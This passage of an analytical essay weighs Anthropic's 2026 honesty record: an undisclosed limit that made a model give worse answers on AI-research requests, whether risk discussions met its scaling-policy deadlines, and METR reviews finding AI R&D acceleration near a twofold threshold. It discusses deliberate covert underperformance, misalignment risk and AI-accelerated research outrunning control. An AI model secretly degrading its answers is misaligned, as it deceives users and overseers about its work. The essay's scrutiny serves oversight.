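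Penn told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to make the model generally available, safely, "as soon as we could". Anthropic hurried the release, launching while UK AISI was partway to a universal jailbreak and accepting overly broad filters rather than waiting for better ones. It was also preparing to sell shares and facing competition from OpenAI. These facts suggest that commercial pressure affected how long Anthropic let the danger it cited in April delay the release, but they don't show that it invented the danger.

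### The unannounced limit on AI research

The launch post did not mention that Fable 5 secretly gave worse answers to requests about building highly capable AI, such as those about systems for training large models or the design of specialised chips. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model's system card described limiting "effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". With these methods, Anthropic could secretly rewrite a request, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training.

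In the launch post, Anthropic had promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs", referring to the model's other filters. The promise was literally true of those filters, but a reader would have assumed that Anthropic told users about all such limits.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the limit in the system card on launch day, because outsiders might never have detected a limit that affected so few requests. But almost nobody will read that disclosure, so it is a poor substitute for a notice on the screen.

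Researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user. After Anthropic reversed the policy a few days later, users who made such requests got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, with a notice in both cases.

The Batch's article treats the limit as one of Fable 5's precautions. The likely safety argument is that AI could speed up the making of more powerful AI until nobody can control it. If AI-assisted AI research is dangerous for that reason, it is dangerous at Anthropic too, and the limit should also cover the company's own staff. That does not fit very well with the staff's heavy use of its models for such research. Anthropic presumably thinks it is more careful than other developers, but it would say the same if it just wanted to stay ahead of them.

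A purely competitive motive doesn't fit perfectly either. According to The Batch, only Fable 5 had the limit, not Mythos 5. Glasswing's partners also included Google and Microsoft, which build rival models. Their access was meant for security work, though, so Anthropic may have relied on its terms of use to prevent other uses.

The reversal helps distinguish Anthropic's commitment to the limit from its commitment to keeping it secret. When critics objected, Anthropic kept the limit but gave up the secrecy almost at once. It therefore seems to have believed in the limit, whatever its reason. There is a reasonable argument for secrecy, since people who can see a block can look for ways around it, but Anthropic evidently did not think that argument was worth defending for long.

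### Did Anthropic follow its own rules?

A company's written policy is another source of predictions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish regular Risk Reports. Under the version in force in March, when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it also had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed that report. It had to do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

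Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its risk discussion on 7 April, 42 days later. The online forum essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late.

Its stronger argument concerns the first duty. Anthropic wrote in April that many Glasswing partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". In the system card, it explained why it was publishing the discussion by quoting the rule about public deployment. So Anthropic apparently counted access for some 50 organisations as public deployment, and it is hard to see why access for a dozen of them in March would not count, though the policy did not define the term.

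A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, and they couldn't use this one. On that reading, Anthropic didn't have to publish anything on 7 April but chose to. The commenter suggested that the passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier card or from a time when Anthropic planned a public release. Another commenter, tired of this kind of defence, complained that Anthropic often implies a commitment, then cites the literal text when people hold it to that commitment. Nobody from Anthropic joined the discussion.

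The argument about the 30-day rule is weaker, as the essay admits. The 30-day period began only when Anthropic "determined" that the model posed significant extra risk, and the policy set no deadline for doing so. Anthropic called the risk from misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its makers did not intend, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It is unclear whether that counts as "significant". The essay also put the question to Claude Opus 4.6, which judged Anthropic more harshly than the essay does.

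On a natural reading, Anthropic probably broke the first rule, but it may have broken neither. If it did break one, a document came out a few weeks late as a result. The vagueness of the rules matters more for someone checking Anthropic's stated reasons. It is hard to clearly break a promise with undefined terms and no deadline, so keeping one is weak evidence of reliability.

### METR's reviews

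The outside evaluator METR has twice compared Anthropic's Risk Reports with evidence the public can't see. Both times it looked at whether AI might speed up research dangerously.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and in summarising the results it had counted one missing answer as a "no".

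The August report matters more here because it dealt with the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the current threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. According to the report, the company had not reached this threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident of this than before.

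METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

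Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public sentence may have been true, but it gave a plain "no" when the result was close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

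Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment. They concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their estimate covers a later period than the August report, so part of the difference between the two accounts could reflect real change.

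Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between safety and making models more capable. That check would have been useful, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, so it was not suppressing a finding.

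Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations, which its policy had counted toward the threshold since July. The company may have changed its mind because of new models, METR's review, or lawyers working on the share sale.

Anthropic also volunteered unflattering news in the August report. It disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety filter, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and revealed an internal model, apparently stronger than Mythos, that it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for the candour, "if we presume they are not silently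 omitting the worst of it". METR could correct the report only because Anthropic had given it access.

### How far a record on one subject carries over to another

Honesty carries over from one situation to another less than people tend to assume. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, at games and at home. How a child behaved in one kind of test was only weakly related to how they behaved in another. But past misconduct does predict more misconduct of the same kind. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that American financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

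It seems sensible to ask how closely a company's new claim resembles the ones that went wrong. Anthropic's lapses are rather similar. It left the limit on AI research out of its launch post, UK AISI's progress out of its June statement, and how close it was to the threshold out of its public Risk Report. Each time, the text was literally accurate, and the awkward detail was in another document. The next time Anthropic summarises its own safeguards or compliance, readers should look for the longer document before believing the summary.

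The record of 2026 should have only a small effect on a reader's trust in an unrelated claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic habitually slants what it says, and expects its claims to be accurate 70% of the time if it does and 95% if it doesn't. The reader should then give any one claim about an 88% chance of being accurate. If the record of 2026 is twice as likely for a company that slants as for one that doesn't, the 30% rises to 46%, and the chance that the next claim is accurate falls to about 83%. That drop justifies another look at an important claim but is far too small to justify rejecting it.

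Critics of the Mythos Preview restriction suspect that Anthropic exaggerates danger to get attention. But in August it played down a danger that it is supposed to watch for under its own policy, which counts slightly against the critics' view. Still, a company could exaggerate what criminals might do with its model, because that makes the model sound impressive, and play down its own laboratory's work, because that work invites regulation.
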